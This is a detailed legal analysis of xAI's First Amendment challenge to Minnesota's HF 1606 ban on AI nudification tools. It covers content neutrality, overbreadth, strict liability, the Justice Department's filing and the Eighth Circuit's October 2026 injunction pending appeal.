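Their better evidence is the exemption for technical skill. If a retoucher working by hand and a Grok user each produce the same realistic picture of a shirtless senator, only Grok's owner can have broken the law. If Minnesota were censoring what the picture shows, it would presumably object to both, so the law must be distinguishing them by how they were made. The state can say that it worries about software that is fast, easy to use and requires no skill.

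The argument for the content reading starts with a user who uploads a photograph of the senator in a suit and asks Grok to put a hat on him, and then to take off his shirt. The model does the same kind of work for both requests. Only the second picture can violate HF 1606, and the only way to tell the two apart is to look at what they depict. xAI made this point when it argued that the law depends on the "content of the images that users create."

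The hat and shirt examples probably matter more than the retoucher example, because a law can restrict both a method and a subject. A ban on machine-printed articles about the governor would still be based on content even if it allowed handwritten ones. Similarly, the exemption for skill limits Minnesota's restriction to one way of making these pictures, but it doesn't show that the state is indifferent to what they contain.

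The state's fallback argument is that even a law about pictures can be content-neutral if its purpose is to prevent harm rather than suppress ideas. Its lawyers cite cases on nude dancing, in which courts held that nudity is not "inherently expressive" and that towns could regulate strip clubs because of the crime around them. They add that HF 1606 treats politicians and pop stars alike. But in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a good purpose does not make a law content-neutral if its wording draws lines by content, and a law can do that without favoring any point of view. In a case with closer facts, *Erznoznik v. City of Jacksonville* (1975), the Court struck down a Florida city's ban on drive-in theaters showing bare breasts or buttocks on screens visible from the street, because the ban discriminated by content.

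*Ness* supports the same conclusion. The Eighth Circuit treated Bloomington's photography ordinance as based on content because officials had to examine the footage to see whether it showed a child. In response, the state cites *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), in which the Supreme Court held that a rule can be neutral even if someone has to read a sign to apply it. But Austin's rule depended on whether a sign advertised something at the same location, while HF 1606 depends on which parts of the body appear in a picture.

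The realism requirement is also awkward for the state, because it makes the ban depend on what a picture would lead a viewer to believe. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), which Ellison's lawyers cite to argue that the ban is neutral, the Supreme Court found a law creating a buffer zone outside abortion clinics content-neutral, but explained that a law concerned with how speech affects its audience would not be. The state can respond that the injury to the woman begins when the software makes the picture, whatever anyone believes. The legislature could have based the ban on that injury alone, but it included what a viewer would believe in the definition.

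Ellison's functional argument is most persuasive for a site that only undresses people in uploaded photographs, because the banned feature is the entire product. A general image generator like Grok can comply only by sorting lawful pictures from unlawful ones based on what they show, so strict scrutiny is the more likely test if the court finds that the claim is properly before it.

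## Is the law too broad, and can it punish a company that did not intend the image?

If xAI is allowed to argue on behalf of Grok's users, a court will have to decide how much lawful speech the ban suppresses and whether Minnesota can penalize a company for pictures it tried to prevent. The suit seems to depend on those two questions, because xAI apparently makes only First Amendment claims. AI Challenge Watch lists two claims, both about free speech, and Ellison's lawyers responded only to free speech claims in August. Musk's social media company also invoked Section 230 when it sued over the election deepfake law. xAI may have left Section 230 out because Grok, unlike a social network, makes the picture itself.

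### How a court tests a law's breadth

The current test comes from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which trade groups for internet companies challenged Florida and Texas laws limiting how social media platforms remove and rank posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had mainly considered Facebook's feed and YouTube's home page, and had not asked how the laws would affect other services, such as private messaging or a payment service like Venmo.

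Justice Elena Kagan described two steps. A court first works out the full range of activities and companies the law covers. It then decides which of those applications violate the First Amendment and compares them with the rest. The challenger wins only if the unconstitutional applications are substantial in relation to the legitimate ones, and it must supply the evidence for both.

Ellison's lawyers also quoted the harsher rule that courts usually apply outside free-speech cases, under which a law survives unless it has no valid applications. *Moody* gives free-speech challengers an easier standard, though Kagan still called it "rigorous."

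The Supreme Court has never set a ratio, but two older cases show how it has made the comparison. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court accepted that a law against child pornography might also cover a few medical textbooks or *National Geographic* photographs, but upheld it because those were a tiny fraction of what it covered. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Court struck down a federal law meant to stop the sale of videos of people crushing small animals, because its wording also covered hunting videos and magazines, which had a far larger market.

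### Pictures the state may forbid

xAI doesn't argue that anyone has a right to turn a classmate's prom photograph into a realistic picture of her in a sex act. For pictures like this, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office relies on *Ferber*, which held that the First Amendment doesn't protect child pornography, largely because producers abuse children to make it.

That reason applies less well to the prom photograph, since nobody abused the girl in front of a camera. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-made child pornography that involved no real children, but it did not rule on altered pictures of real children. The Eighth Circuit considered such a picture in *United States v. Anderson* (2014), where a man had put his underage half-sister's face on a photograph of an adult woman having sex. The court treated the image as speech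 and applied strict scrutiny, but upheld the prosecution because of the harm to the girl. *Anderson* binds Judge Frank, so Minnesota could probably defend this part of the ban even under strict scrutiny.

Images of adults are more complicated. The state cites *Miller v. California* (1973), which allows states to ban obscenity. Under *Miller*, a work is obscene if it appeals to prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious value. Nudity alone doesn't meet that test, so a fake of a colleague standing naked in her office probably isn't obscene, though one of her having sex might well be.

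In *State v. Casillas* (2020), a man used his former girlfriend's passwords to get a sexual video of her and sent it to other people. Ellison's lawyers cite the case to argue that nonconsensual sexual images are "constitutionally unprotected." But the Minnesota Supreme Court treated the video as protected speech and upheld the state's revenge-porn statute under strict scrutiny because the legislature had drafted it narrowly. A person violates that statute only by intentionally spreading an image when he knows, or should know, that the person in it doesn't consent. The statute also exempts images that serve the public interest. HF 1606 has none of these limits, so *Casillas* supports the law's aim much better than it supports the way the law is written.

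### Swimwear, shirtless men and consent

xAI's objection starts with the list of intimate parts, which doesn't limit "breast" to women. On its face the ban therefore covers a realistic edit that takes a man out of his winter coat and puts him in swimming trunks, just as it covers a bikini edit.

In its brief, Attorney General Ellison's office effectively concedes that the ban covers ordinary swimwear. It contrasts a competitive swimmer who appears in a Speedo with a clothed man whom software puts into one. The swimmer chose to show his body and the other man did not, and the office writes that the ban "only reaches the latter." That difference is a sensible explanation of why the second picture might upset someone, but both pictures show a man in ordinary swimwear.

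The wording also doesn't quite track what the person chose to show. If a user uploads only a portrait of the swimmer, Grok's picture of him in a Speedo shows thighs that the portrait didn't, even though he wears a Speedo at every meet. The state could reply that the statute refers to "an original" image and that some photograph from a meet would do, but then a provider would have to know what other photographs exist. Restoring an old beach picture is usually safe because the original already shows the person's legs. If the lower half has been torn off, it is less clear whether Grok may fill it in.

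HF 1606 applies even when the person pictured consents. Reason's *Minnesota’s nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026) objects that a service could owe a penalty for letting someone make a picture of herself in a bikini. Ellison's lawyers answer that an adult who wants a nude photograph of herself can take one. They borrow the argument from *Green*, a case about digital locks on copyrighted works. The challengers in that case gave the hypothetical example of a teacher who needed to break a DVD's encryption to show clips in class, and the court replied that she could use a DVD player with a fast-forward button.

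This works when a camera can produce the same picture, but not for a woman considering breast reconstruction who wants to see how she might look afterwards, which nobody can photograph yet. She could get around the ban by uploading a nude photograph, since the original would then already show the intimate part. The law would in effect push her to give an AI company a real nude picture of herself to get an artificial one, which can't be what legislators wanted.

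The Minnesota Supreme Court might be able to narrow the law, and federal courts must accept a state supreme court's reading of its state's statutes. Ellison's lawyers asked Judge Frank to send that court the question of what "intimate part" means if he was in doubt. The court might limit "breast" to women, but it would have a harder time narrowing "inner thigh."

### Does the realism requirement exempt satire?

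xAI's example of JB Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers depends on the other half of the definition, the realism requirement. A sumo wrestler's loincloth leaves the buttocks, thighs and chest bare, so a picture made from photographs of the two men in suits shows intimate parts that the originals did not. According to the Attorney General's Office, however, the requirement "fully exempts parody and satire," because parody is by definition something that nobody could reasonably take as fact.

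Whether that is right depends on what the reasonable person may consider. If she looks only at the image, and Grok has made it convincing, she may see nothing to suggest that the thighs aren't Christie's. The statute's phrase "so realistic that" supports this reading, under which the picture violates the ban even though everyone knows it is a joke. If she may also consider how unlikely it is that two well-known politicians held a sumo match, she won't believe the bodies are real, and the ban won't cover the satire.

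But the reading that protects satire also weakens the law where Minnesota most needs it. If a boy nudified a classmate and labeled the image "made with AI," no reasonable viewer would believe the body was hers, but she would still be humiliated. The state can't comfortably argue that context exempts the sumo picture unless it explains why the label doesn't exempt the boy's image.

Another difficulty is that xAI has to decide whether to make a picture before anyone has written a caption, so it can't know whether users will post it with a label marking it as parody. In *Kohls*, the mock Harris ad was an obvious parody with its label but arguably a deepfake without it.

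Elsewhere the state's brief undercuts its own exemption. Ellison's lawyers wrote that satire depicting a politician as a shirtless strongman is fine as long as nobody makes it with an automatic tool, and they suggested Photoshop. They would not need to suggest another tool if the realism requirement already protected the picture. They also told the judge that xAI was wrong to think the ban covered its pictures of politicians in a boxing ring and in the Lincoln Memorial's reflecting pool, but they did not analyze either picture. Reason notes that President Trump had posted a fake picture of the pool scene, with Vice President JD Vance and others in the water. It also cites a *South Park* parody with a fake video of Trump wandering naked in a desert.

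Kosseff, too, thinks the ban applies to satire of public officials. In *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (MPR News, 2026), he said the lack of a consent exception was probably xAI's most important point.

The table below assumes that each picture starts from a photo of a real, clothed person. The last column is an estimate of how courts would rule, and reasonable lawyers would dispute parts of it.

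| Picture | Does the ban cover it? | Could a well-drafted law forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Child in a sex act | Yes | Yes |
| Adult naked, without her consent | Yes | Probably |
| Adult in a bikini, without her consent | Yes | Unclear |
| Adult naked or in swimwear, at her own request | Yes | Probably not |
| Photorealistic politicians as sumo wrestlers | Disputed | Probably not |
| Cartoon or coloring page | No | Doesn't arise |

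### Which side is larger?

Nobody gave Judge Frank a count of the lawful pictures. The Attorney General's Office pointed out that xAI gave exact figures in its complaint for suspended accounts and reports of abuse, but said only that there were "many" lawful pictures. Quoting *Green*, the state's lawyers argued that a handful of clever examples is not the "lopsided ratio" that a facial challenge needs.

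RAINN told legislators that 96 percent of manipulated images in 2023 were nonconsensual, sexually explicit pictures of women. That figure is weak evidence of how people use Grok, because it predates Grok Imagine and a general-purpose editor probably gets many requests that a site built for undressing people does not. If the figure did describe how people use Grok, xAI's overbreadth claim would fail.

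The bikini pictures may matter more than anything else in the table. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted swimwear and underwear in its estimate of 3 million sexualized images, so such edits could be a large share of what HF 1606 covers. If a state may forbid nonconsensual bikini edits of private people, the law's legitimate applications would seem to outnumber the others. But if the First Amendment protects these edits, a very large group of pictures supports xAI's argument that the law is too broad. There are good arguments both ways. The picture can humiliate a woman and contributes nothing to public debate, but it shows no more of her than a swimwear catalog would, and neither *Miller* nor *Casillas* covers it.

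On the evidence so far, the state would probably win the count, mainly because xAI has the burden and submitted only one declaration. According to the state's brief, the Eighth Circuit ruled against challengers to Iowa laws on this ground twice in 2026. One of those decisions, *Shamrock Hills v. Iowa*, came two days before Ellison's lawyers filed the brief.

xAI's best hope may be to avoid counting. If HF 1606 draws its line by what pictures show, every application raises the same question, whether the legislature could have achieved its aim with a narrower law. In August 2024, the federal appeals court in California reasoned this way in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. It let a facial challenge go forward against a rule that online businesses report on risks to children, because the rule created the same free-speech problem for each business. That decision doesn't bind courts in Minnesota, however,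 and Ellison's lawyers cite a 2026 ruling in other litigation between the same parties, in which the same court insisted on a full record.

### Can Minnesota penalize a company that tried to stop the image?

xAI's other main objection would remain even if legislators cut the list of intimate parts to a few words. Because liability under HF 1606 is strict, a company that forbids nudification, filters requests for it and bans the users who try it can owe the same maximum penalty as a site that advertises undressing.

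Suppose an image tool receives a million requests a month from Minnesotans, and 1,000 of them are attempts to nudify someone. If its filters stop 99.5 percent of those attempts, five get through, and the company faces up to $2.5 million in penalties. To catch the last five, it would have to refuse anything that looks remotely similar, and it might turn away thousands of people with lawful requests. Kosseff told MPR News that, by xAI's account, offering the technology in Minnesota on these terms makes no business sense.

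The Supreme Court accepted an argument like this in *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made it a crime for a bookseller to have an obscene book in his shop, whether or not he knew what was in it. Although the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, the justices struck down the ordinance because of its effect on lawful books. A careful bookseller would stock only books he had read, so his customers would lose access to lawful books he had not read.

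*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) applied similar reasoning to threats. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he didn't know, and Colorado convicted him without having to show that he understood how frightening they were. The Supreme Court required at least recklessness, meaning the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threats. People cannot always tell which statements count as threats, and if they risk prison for an honest mistake, they will avoid lawful statements that come close.

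Both were criminal cases, and HF 1606 is a civil law, but that distinction only partly helps the state. *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the best-known decision on fault and speech, arose from a $500,000 civil libel verdict. The justices thought that fear of damages could silence people more effectively than fear of prosecution. Ten years later, in *Gertz v. Robert Welch*, the Court let states choose their own standard for libels of private people, as long as they did not impose liability without fault.

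Unlike a bookseller, who can't read every book, xAI can run software over every picture before a user sees it. Its model also makes the picture, whereas a bookseller sells other people's work. Courts often hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous products. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* explains that a negligence suit requires proof that the company breached a duty of care, while product liability does not center on fault. But the article also finds that both kinds of suit generally raise First Amendment issues when they target what an AI produces.

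The state answers that xAI knows what its tool does. The Attorney General's Office wrote that the company can evidently identify and count illegal uses, yet "has failed to stop the flood," and compared it to an ostrich. The state's lawyers also noted that SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from lawsuits over Grok's images and other claims. They could have added that *Smith* protected a bookseller who didn't know what was on his shelves, and that the Supreme Court left open whether a law could require him to investigate. The company can hardly claim that kind of ignorance after sending the authorities more than 70,000 reports of abusive material in a year.

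This is the state's best argument on breadth, and it would justify a law against providers who know of the danger and do too little about it. But HF 1606 doesn't require Ellison to prove either of these things about xAI, and it also applies to a small developer who took every reasonable precaution and had no warning. Evidence that one defendant was careless doesn't fix that breadth. The brief also relies on *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which the Supreme Court wrote that when a product spreads infringement widely, suing its distributor may be the only practical option. But the Court held the file-sharing companies in that case liable for intentionally promoting infringement.

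The word "allow" might offer the state a better defense. In ordinary English, a homeowner does not allow a burglar in if the burglar picks the lock. A Minnesota court could read HF 1606 to cover only providers that permit nudification or fail to take reasonable steps against it, which would bring the law much closer to *Smith*. Ellison's lawyers did not propose this reading in August. They defended the law as requiring no proof of knowledge, perhaps because every large company could spend years arguing that its steps were reasonable.

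Kosseff's November 2026 article for Lawfare centers on this issue. He thought the Eighth Circuit's review may settle what state of mind AI companies must have before a state can hold them liable, but he did not predict who would win. In July he had said that xAI had strong arguments, but that Minnesota had an easier case than California did with its election deepfake law, because intimate fakes are further from political debate.

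### What the Justice Department told the court

On August 18, the Justice Department gave the judge a comparison of HF 1606 with federal law, signed by Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, the department's third-ranking official. It drew on the PROTECT Act, a 2003 law aimed largely at child pornography, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. The Next Web reports that HF 1606 lacks three main limits found in federal law, which requires that a person act knowingly, exempts matters of public concern, and applies to images of adults only when the adult did not consent.

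The department also objected to the definition of "intimate part." In a filing quoted in Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), it wrote that the Minnesota law, unlike federal law, would cover an artificial image of "a shirtless man in a swimming pool."

The rest of the filing was about policy. The department tied its warning about heavy state rules to national security and a race with foreign adversaries over AI. Raw Story notes that the department invoked President Trump's December 2025 executive order, which told it to challenge state AI laws he considers burdensome. But Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* points out that the department never explicitly asked the judge to grant the injunction.

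The policy argument has little to do with the First Amendment, since a state law can slow an industry or go further than Congress did without violating free speech. The comparison with federal law is more useful to xAI because it shows that legislators can write a law against sexual deepfakes that takes account of consent, knowledge and public concern.

Klasfeld (2026), in *Saturday Rewind*, questioned the department's motives, noting that Musk is Trump's biggest donor and that Woodward had represented one of Trump's co-defendants. The suspicion is understandable, but Klasfeld also reports that two groups without such ties, the American Civil Liberties Union's Minnesota branch and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, had worried about the law's reach too.

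### Would a narrower law protect people as well?

Strict scrutiny would require Minnesota to show that any less restrictive law would be less effective. xAI offers three alternatives. Two are existing laws that deal with the spread of sexual fakes, Minnesota's earlier deepfake statute and the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The third is a rewrite of HF 1606 that xAI's lawyer suggested at the August hearing.

The Attorney General's Office compared the existing laws to setting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak. Those laws do nothing until someone finds the image, as Kimble also argued at the hearing. By then, in the state's view, the image has already injured the person's dignity. The state's lawyers added that xAI's own reports of abuse piled up while these laws were in force.

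This is a persuasive answer to the laws xAI named. A 48-hour removal rule would have started far too late for someone like Mallory Jones, who learned of the pictures of her after seven months. A court could reasonably find that Minnesota needs some law aimed at providers.

It doesn't follow that Minnesota needs this law. The law is harder to justify when compared with one that also targets providers, but covers only nudity and sexual acts, exempts consenting adults and public debate, and penalizes companies that fail to take reasonable precautions. Such a law would still stop the leak, and the state's argument about timing doesn't show why it would protect women less well.

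The state could make a decent case for leaving out a consent exception. An image tool can't verify that the woman in an uploaded photograph agreed, and a man willing to nudify a colleague would also be willing to tick a box saying she did. RAINN's material mentions a study in which fewer than half of nudification apps asked about consent. If anyone could claim the exception by lying, the law might have little effect. A reasonable-precautions standard would also weaken the law, because the state would have to prove what a company could have done, using evidence mostly held by the company.

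Ellison's lawyers have more difficulty with satire and swimwear. They argue that HF 1606 is narrow because it blocks one feature, which xAI can switch off, and leaves the rest of the tool alone. They cite *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), in which the Supreme Court wrote that "targeted blocking" restricts less speech than a ban does. But in that case, households could ask their cable company to block sexual channels, and everyone else could keep watching. Under HF 1606, a provider must block the picture for every user, including the person in it.

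Mealey's *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI’s Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026) reports that Ellison's motion to dismiss defends the law's "focus on child and revenge pornography." If the law covered only that material, xAI would have little to object to. The Senate bill originally used a narrower definition by referring to section 604.32, the civil statute on sexual deepfakes. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to explain what protection that version lacked.

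## Did the refusal survive on appeal?

The refusal still stands, but Minnesota cannot enforce the law for now. xAI appealed the September 4 ruling that denied it a preliminary injunction, and on October 2 the Eighth Circuit barred enforcement of the law while it considers that appeal. The court has not decided whether Judge Frank was wrong. The July 31 order never reached the appeals court.

### Why xAI appealed in September rather than July

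A party to a federal lawsuit usually has to wait for the final judgment before it can appeal. Congress made an exception in 28 U.S.C. § 1292 for orders that grant or refuse an injunction, because a wrong ruling can do lasting damage while the case continues. Courts don't ordinarily extend the exception to temporary restraining orders (TROs), which tend to expire or be replaced by a fuller ruling before an appeals court could act.

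Judges sometimes look at the practical effect of a ruling rather than its label. In *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* (2025), Venezuelan detainees in Texas feared that the government would deport them within hours, and the trial judge had not acted on their emergency request. The Supreme Court held that his inaction amounted to refusing an injunction, so they could appeal. xAI could have made a similar argument on the night of July 31, but it would probably have lost. Judge Frank had set a hearing for August 19, and until then the company could reduce its risk by tightening Grok's filters. The detainees had no such option, and the government maintained that it could not bring back people it deported by mistake.

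Judge Frank had converted the emergency motion into a motion for a preliminary injunction, so his September ruling clearly fell within § 1292. Ticong reported that xAI filed its notice of appeal the day it lost.

### The September 9 ruling

Filing an appeal doesn't suspend a law, so xAI needed an injunction pending appeal, which blocks enforcement only while a higher court reviews a ruling. The federal rules ordinarily require a party to ask the trial judge for one first, even if he has just refused nearly the same thing. The request can still succeed, because a judge may believe he ruled correctly but think the question is close enough to protect the losing side during the appeal.

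Judge Frank refused xAI's request, standing by his view that the company had waited too long and had not shown enough irreparable harm, as Miller reported on September 9. xAI could then take the same request to the Eighth Circuit, which granted it 23 days later.

| Date | Court | What xAI wanted | Result | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 31 | District court | TRO before August 1 | Denied | Delay |
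| September 4 | District court | Injunction for the length of the lawsuit | Denied | No irreparable harm; public interest |
| September 9 | District court | Injunction during the appeal | Denied | Delay; too little harm |
| October 2 | Eighth Circuit | Injunction during the appeal | Granted | None |

### The test for relief during an appeal

The leading case is *Nken v. Holder* (2009), in which a man from Cameroon sought to stay in the United States while a court reviewed his deportation order. The Supreme Court told judges to ask whether the applicant has made a strong showing that he will probably succeed, whether he will suffer irreparable injury without the court's help, whether that help would substantially injure others, and where the public interest lies. It called the first two questions the most critical and said that a "better than negligible" chance of success is not enough.

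Nken wanted a stay, an order that suspends another order. A stay would not have helped xAI, because suspending Judge Frank's refusal would have left the law in force. The company needed the appeals court to issue its own injunction. In *Shrink Missouri Government PAC v. Adams* (1998), the Eighth Circuit held that such a request calls for the same inquiry as an ordinary preliminary injunction, so xAI had to pass essentially the same test it had just failed twice.

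xAI did have one advantage on appeal. The Eighth Circuit regards likelihood of success as the most important factor, as it explained in *Brady v. NFL* (2011), and Judge Frank had never reached that factor. xAI could ask the appeals judges to start with the First Amendment and, citing *Elrod* and *Swanson*, to treat a probable violation as strong evidence of irreparable harm. Appeals judges defer much less to a trial judge on the law than on the facts. If they thought Judge Frank had applied the wrong legal rule about lost speech, his finding of no irreparable harm would have carried little weight.

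### What each side told the appeals court

xAI disputed the finding that it had delayed its suit, and repeated that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against nudified or sexualized images of real people, according to the Reuters report that MPR News published. Minnesota urged the court to leave the law in force.

By September the argument about delay was somewhat weaker. In July the state could fairly complain that it had four days to answer a complicated constitutional claim. Since then its lawyers had filed a full brief and argued at a hearing, so the late start no longer hurt them much. The other half of the argument was that a company in real fear would have sued sooner. xAI could now answer that it had changed its product in August and appealed within hours of losing. The state's natural reply is that a quick appeal in September doesn't excuse the delay in May. Otherwise any challenger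 could sue at the last minute, lose, and get its injunction from the appeals court a few weeks later.

The point about safeguards made a large penalty look less likely, which weakened xAI's claim of irreparable harm. But it also helped xAI by suggesting that Minnesotans would lose little if the law were on hold, because Grok would go on refusing most of these requests. That argument is less convincing given that xAI told Judge Frank it had made its filters stricter in Minnesota because of the ban. Without the threat of penalties, some of that protection might disappear.

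Reuters summarized the state's position by quoting a phrase about the "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material that products like Grok Imagine generate. The same phrase appears on the first page of the brief the Minnesota Attorney General's Office had given Judge Frank in August. This material is the worst of what the law covers, but citing it is an imperfect argument against a temporary injunction, because the material is a crime even without HF 1606. The state would have to show what the ban adds. Its best answer is probably that criminal law mostly applies to people who know what they are making or sharing, while HF 1606 makes the company pay even when it doesn't know.

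### What can anyone infer from an unexplained order?

The Eighth Circuit's order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* (Carmenaty, 2026), a story on KNOX News Radio's website credited to the television station WCCO. Neither Carmenaty nor Reuters named the judges who issued the order, though the court sometimes names them on short orders like this one. For example, its September order denying a stay in *Congressman Robert Onder, et al. v. State of Missouri* (2026) lists Judges Loken, Stras and Smith.

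Courts also sometimes explain their decisions at this stage. In January the Eighth Circuit suspended an injunction that limited federal immigration officers in the Twin Cities. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Eighth Circuit Suspends Injunction Related to Federal Immigration Enforcement in Minnesota* (2026), Judges Bobby Shepherd and David Stras wrote that the injunction was unlikely to survive the government's appeal. The Fifth Circuit let Texas enforce a law requiring app stores to verify users' ages. It applied *Nken* and found that Texas had made a strong showing that it would probably succeed.

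An unexplained order may reveal little about whether judges think a law is valid, as a recent dispute over a Mississippi law on children's use of social media shows. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit let the state enforce the law but gave no reason, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene in *NetChoice v. Fitch*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with that result even though he thought the law was probably unconstitutional, because the challenger, NetChoice, had not shown that the balance of harms was in its favor.

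A grant supports safer conclusions than a refusal, though, because a judge can refuse an injunction on a single factor but normally has to be satisfied on both likely success and irreparable harm before granting one. If the Eighth Circuit judges followed their own precedents, most of them thought that xAI had a good chance of winning and that waiting would cause it irreparable harm. That is a real setback for Minnesota. Nothing in the order shows which argument persuaded them. They may have been troubled by strict liability, the lack of a consent exception or the long list of intimate parts, and each would require a different change to the law.

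The order also doesn't bind the judges who will eventually decide the appeal, who may be different people with much more time to read. *Shrink Missouri* shows that a temporary order may not match the final outcome. The Eighth Circuit blocked Missouri's limits on campaign contributions while a political committee appealed, and then struck the limits down. In 2000 the Supreme Court reversed that decision and upheld the limits.

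### Can the order be reconciled with *Kohls*?

Eight months earlier, the same court had affirmed the denial of an injunction in *Kohls*, largely because of delay. The two results are consistent, since *Kohls* did not require judges to give delay much weight, and a judge could easily find Franson's 16-month delay significant but not xAI's 81 days.

The court was also deciding a different question in each case. In February, after full briefing and oral argument, it considered only whether the trial judge had abused her discretion and did not address the constitutional question. In October it was deciding for itself whether to issue an injunction, which gave it reason to look at the First Amendment claim. The court also usually hears cases in panels of three judges, so a different panel may simply have taken a different view of delay.

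*Maixner* requires evidence of irreparable harm, and xAI submitted very little with its original motion, so the October order is harder to reconcile with that opinion. The appeals judges may have thought that the restrictions xAI placed on Grok in August supplied the evidence that the *Maixner* plaintiffs lacked. They may also have given more weight to the possible penalties than Judge Frank did. Trial judges in Minnesota still have to follow both opinions, but they can't know how the xAI order fits with them until the court explains it.

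### Whom does the injunction protect?

The appeals court's injunction probably stops only Ellison and his staff from enforcing HF 1606, and only against xAI. Ellison is the only defendant, and xAI's July motion asked for an order barring enforcement "against xAI," according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. Other companies probably still have to obey the law, although Reuters wrote that the appeals court had put it on hold and Carmenaty wrote that the court had paused enforcement. Neither report quotes the court's sentence granting the injunction or gives the terms of xAI's later request, so the injunction may reach further if xAI asked for more the second time.

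The owner of an undressing site would therefore be unwise to treat the October headlines as permission. After *CASA*, a federal court would need an unusual reason to protect companies that never sued, and a one-sentence order is unlikely to contain one.

Under *Jackson*, the injunction also does not stop the people in the pictures from suing xAI. The company would certainly cite the Eighth Circuit's order in such a case, but the order gives no reasoning, so there would be little to discuss.

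xAI can now loosen its Minnesota filters without facing an immediate suit by Ellison, but it would still risk private claims, and possibly state penalties later if the courts uphold the law. Neither report says whether xAI has loosened them. A cautious company might well leave the filters alone until the appeal is over.

Carmenaty also wrote that the appeals court "overturned" the decision that had kept the law enforceable. If the Eighth Circuit later affirms that decision, the injunction will end and Ellison will be able to enforce the law against xAI again.

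### Where the case stood in early December 2026

The appeal was still pending when Kosseff wrote about it on November 4. Coverage of the case gives no date for oral argument and mentions no briefs from outside groups in the appeals court. The Justice Department's August filing went to Judge Frank, not the appeals court. Under the federal appellate rules, outside groups supporting xAI would normally file within a week of the company's opening brief.

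*Kohls* gives a rough idea of how long the appeal might take. The losing side filed its opening brief on April 18, 2025, about three months after the trial judge ruled, according to *Kohls v. Ellison*, a web page by the plaintiffs' lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The Eighth Circuit heard argument that October and decided in February 2026, 13 months after the ruling. At that pace, xAI's opening brief would be due around December 11, 2026, and the court would decide in early October 2027. The injunction would have lasted about a year, roughly six times as long as the law was enforceable against xAI. The court could move faster, since federal law requires judges to prioritize cases about preliminary injunctions.

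Ellison's office could ask the Supreme Court to lift the injunction sooner. The office told WCCO that it "respectfully but strongly" disagreed with the order and would defend the law "as the appeal proceeds," which suggests that it planned to make its case in the Eighth Circuit first.

The rest of the lawsuit remains with Judge Frank, including the state's motion to dismiss, which MPR News (2026) described as pending on September 4. No ruling has been reported since. The state argues in the motion that the ban "survives under any level of scrutiny," as MLex quoted it, so deciding the motion could require him to take up the constitutional question he has avoided. He may prefer to wait. If he dismissed the case now, xAI would appeal that judgment too, and the present appeal, along with the injunction that depends on it, would probably lose its purpose. The company would then need to ask for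 protection again.

The legislature could also change the dispute by amending HF 1606 in its next regular session, which opens on January 5, 2027. Legislators could add an exception for consent, return to the narrower definition in the original Senate bill, or require some fault on the company's part. Any of these might make much of xAI's appeal moot. New York City changed a gun rule in 2019, after the Supreme Court had agreed to review it, and in 2020 the Court held that the claim against the old rule was moot. The coverage reports no proposal to amend HF 1606, and no other state that has changed its own law because of the October order. Legislators in the six other states of the Eighth Circuit, which include Missouri and Iowa, have some reason to wait, because a reasoned opinion in this case would also bind their federal trial courts.
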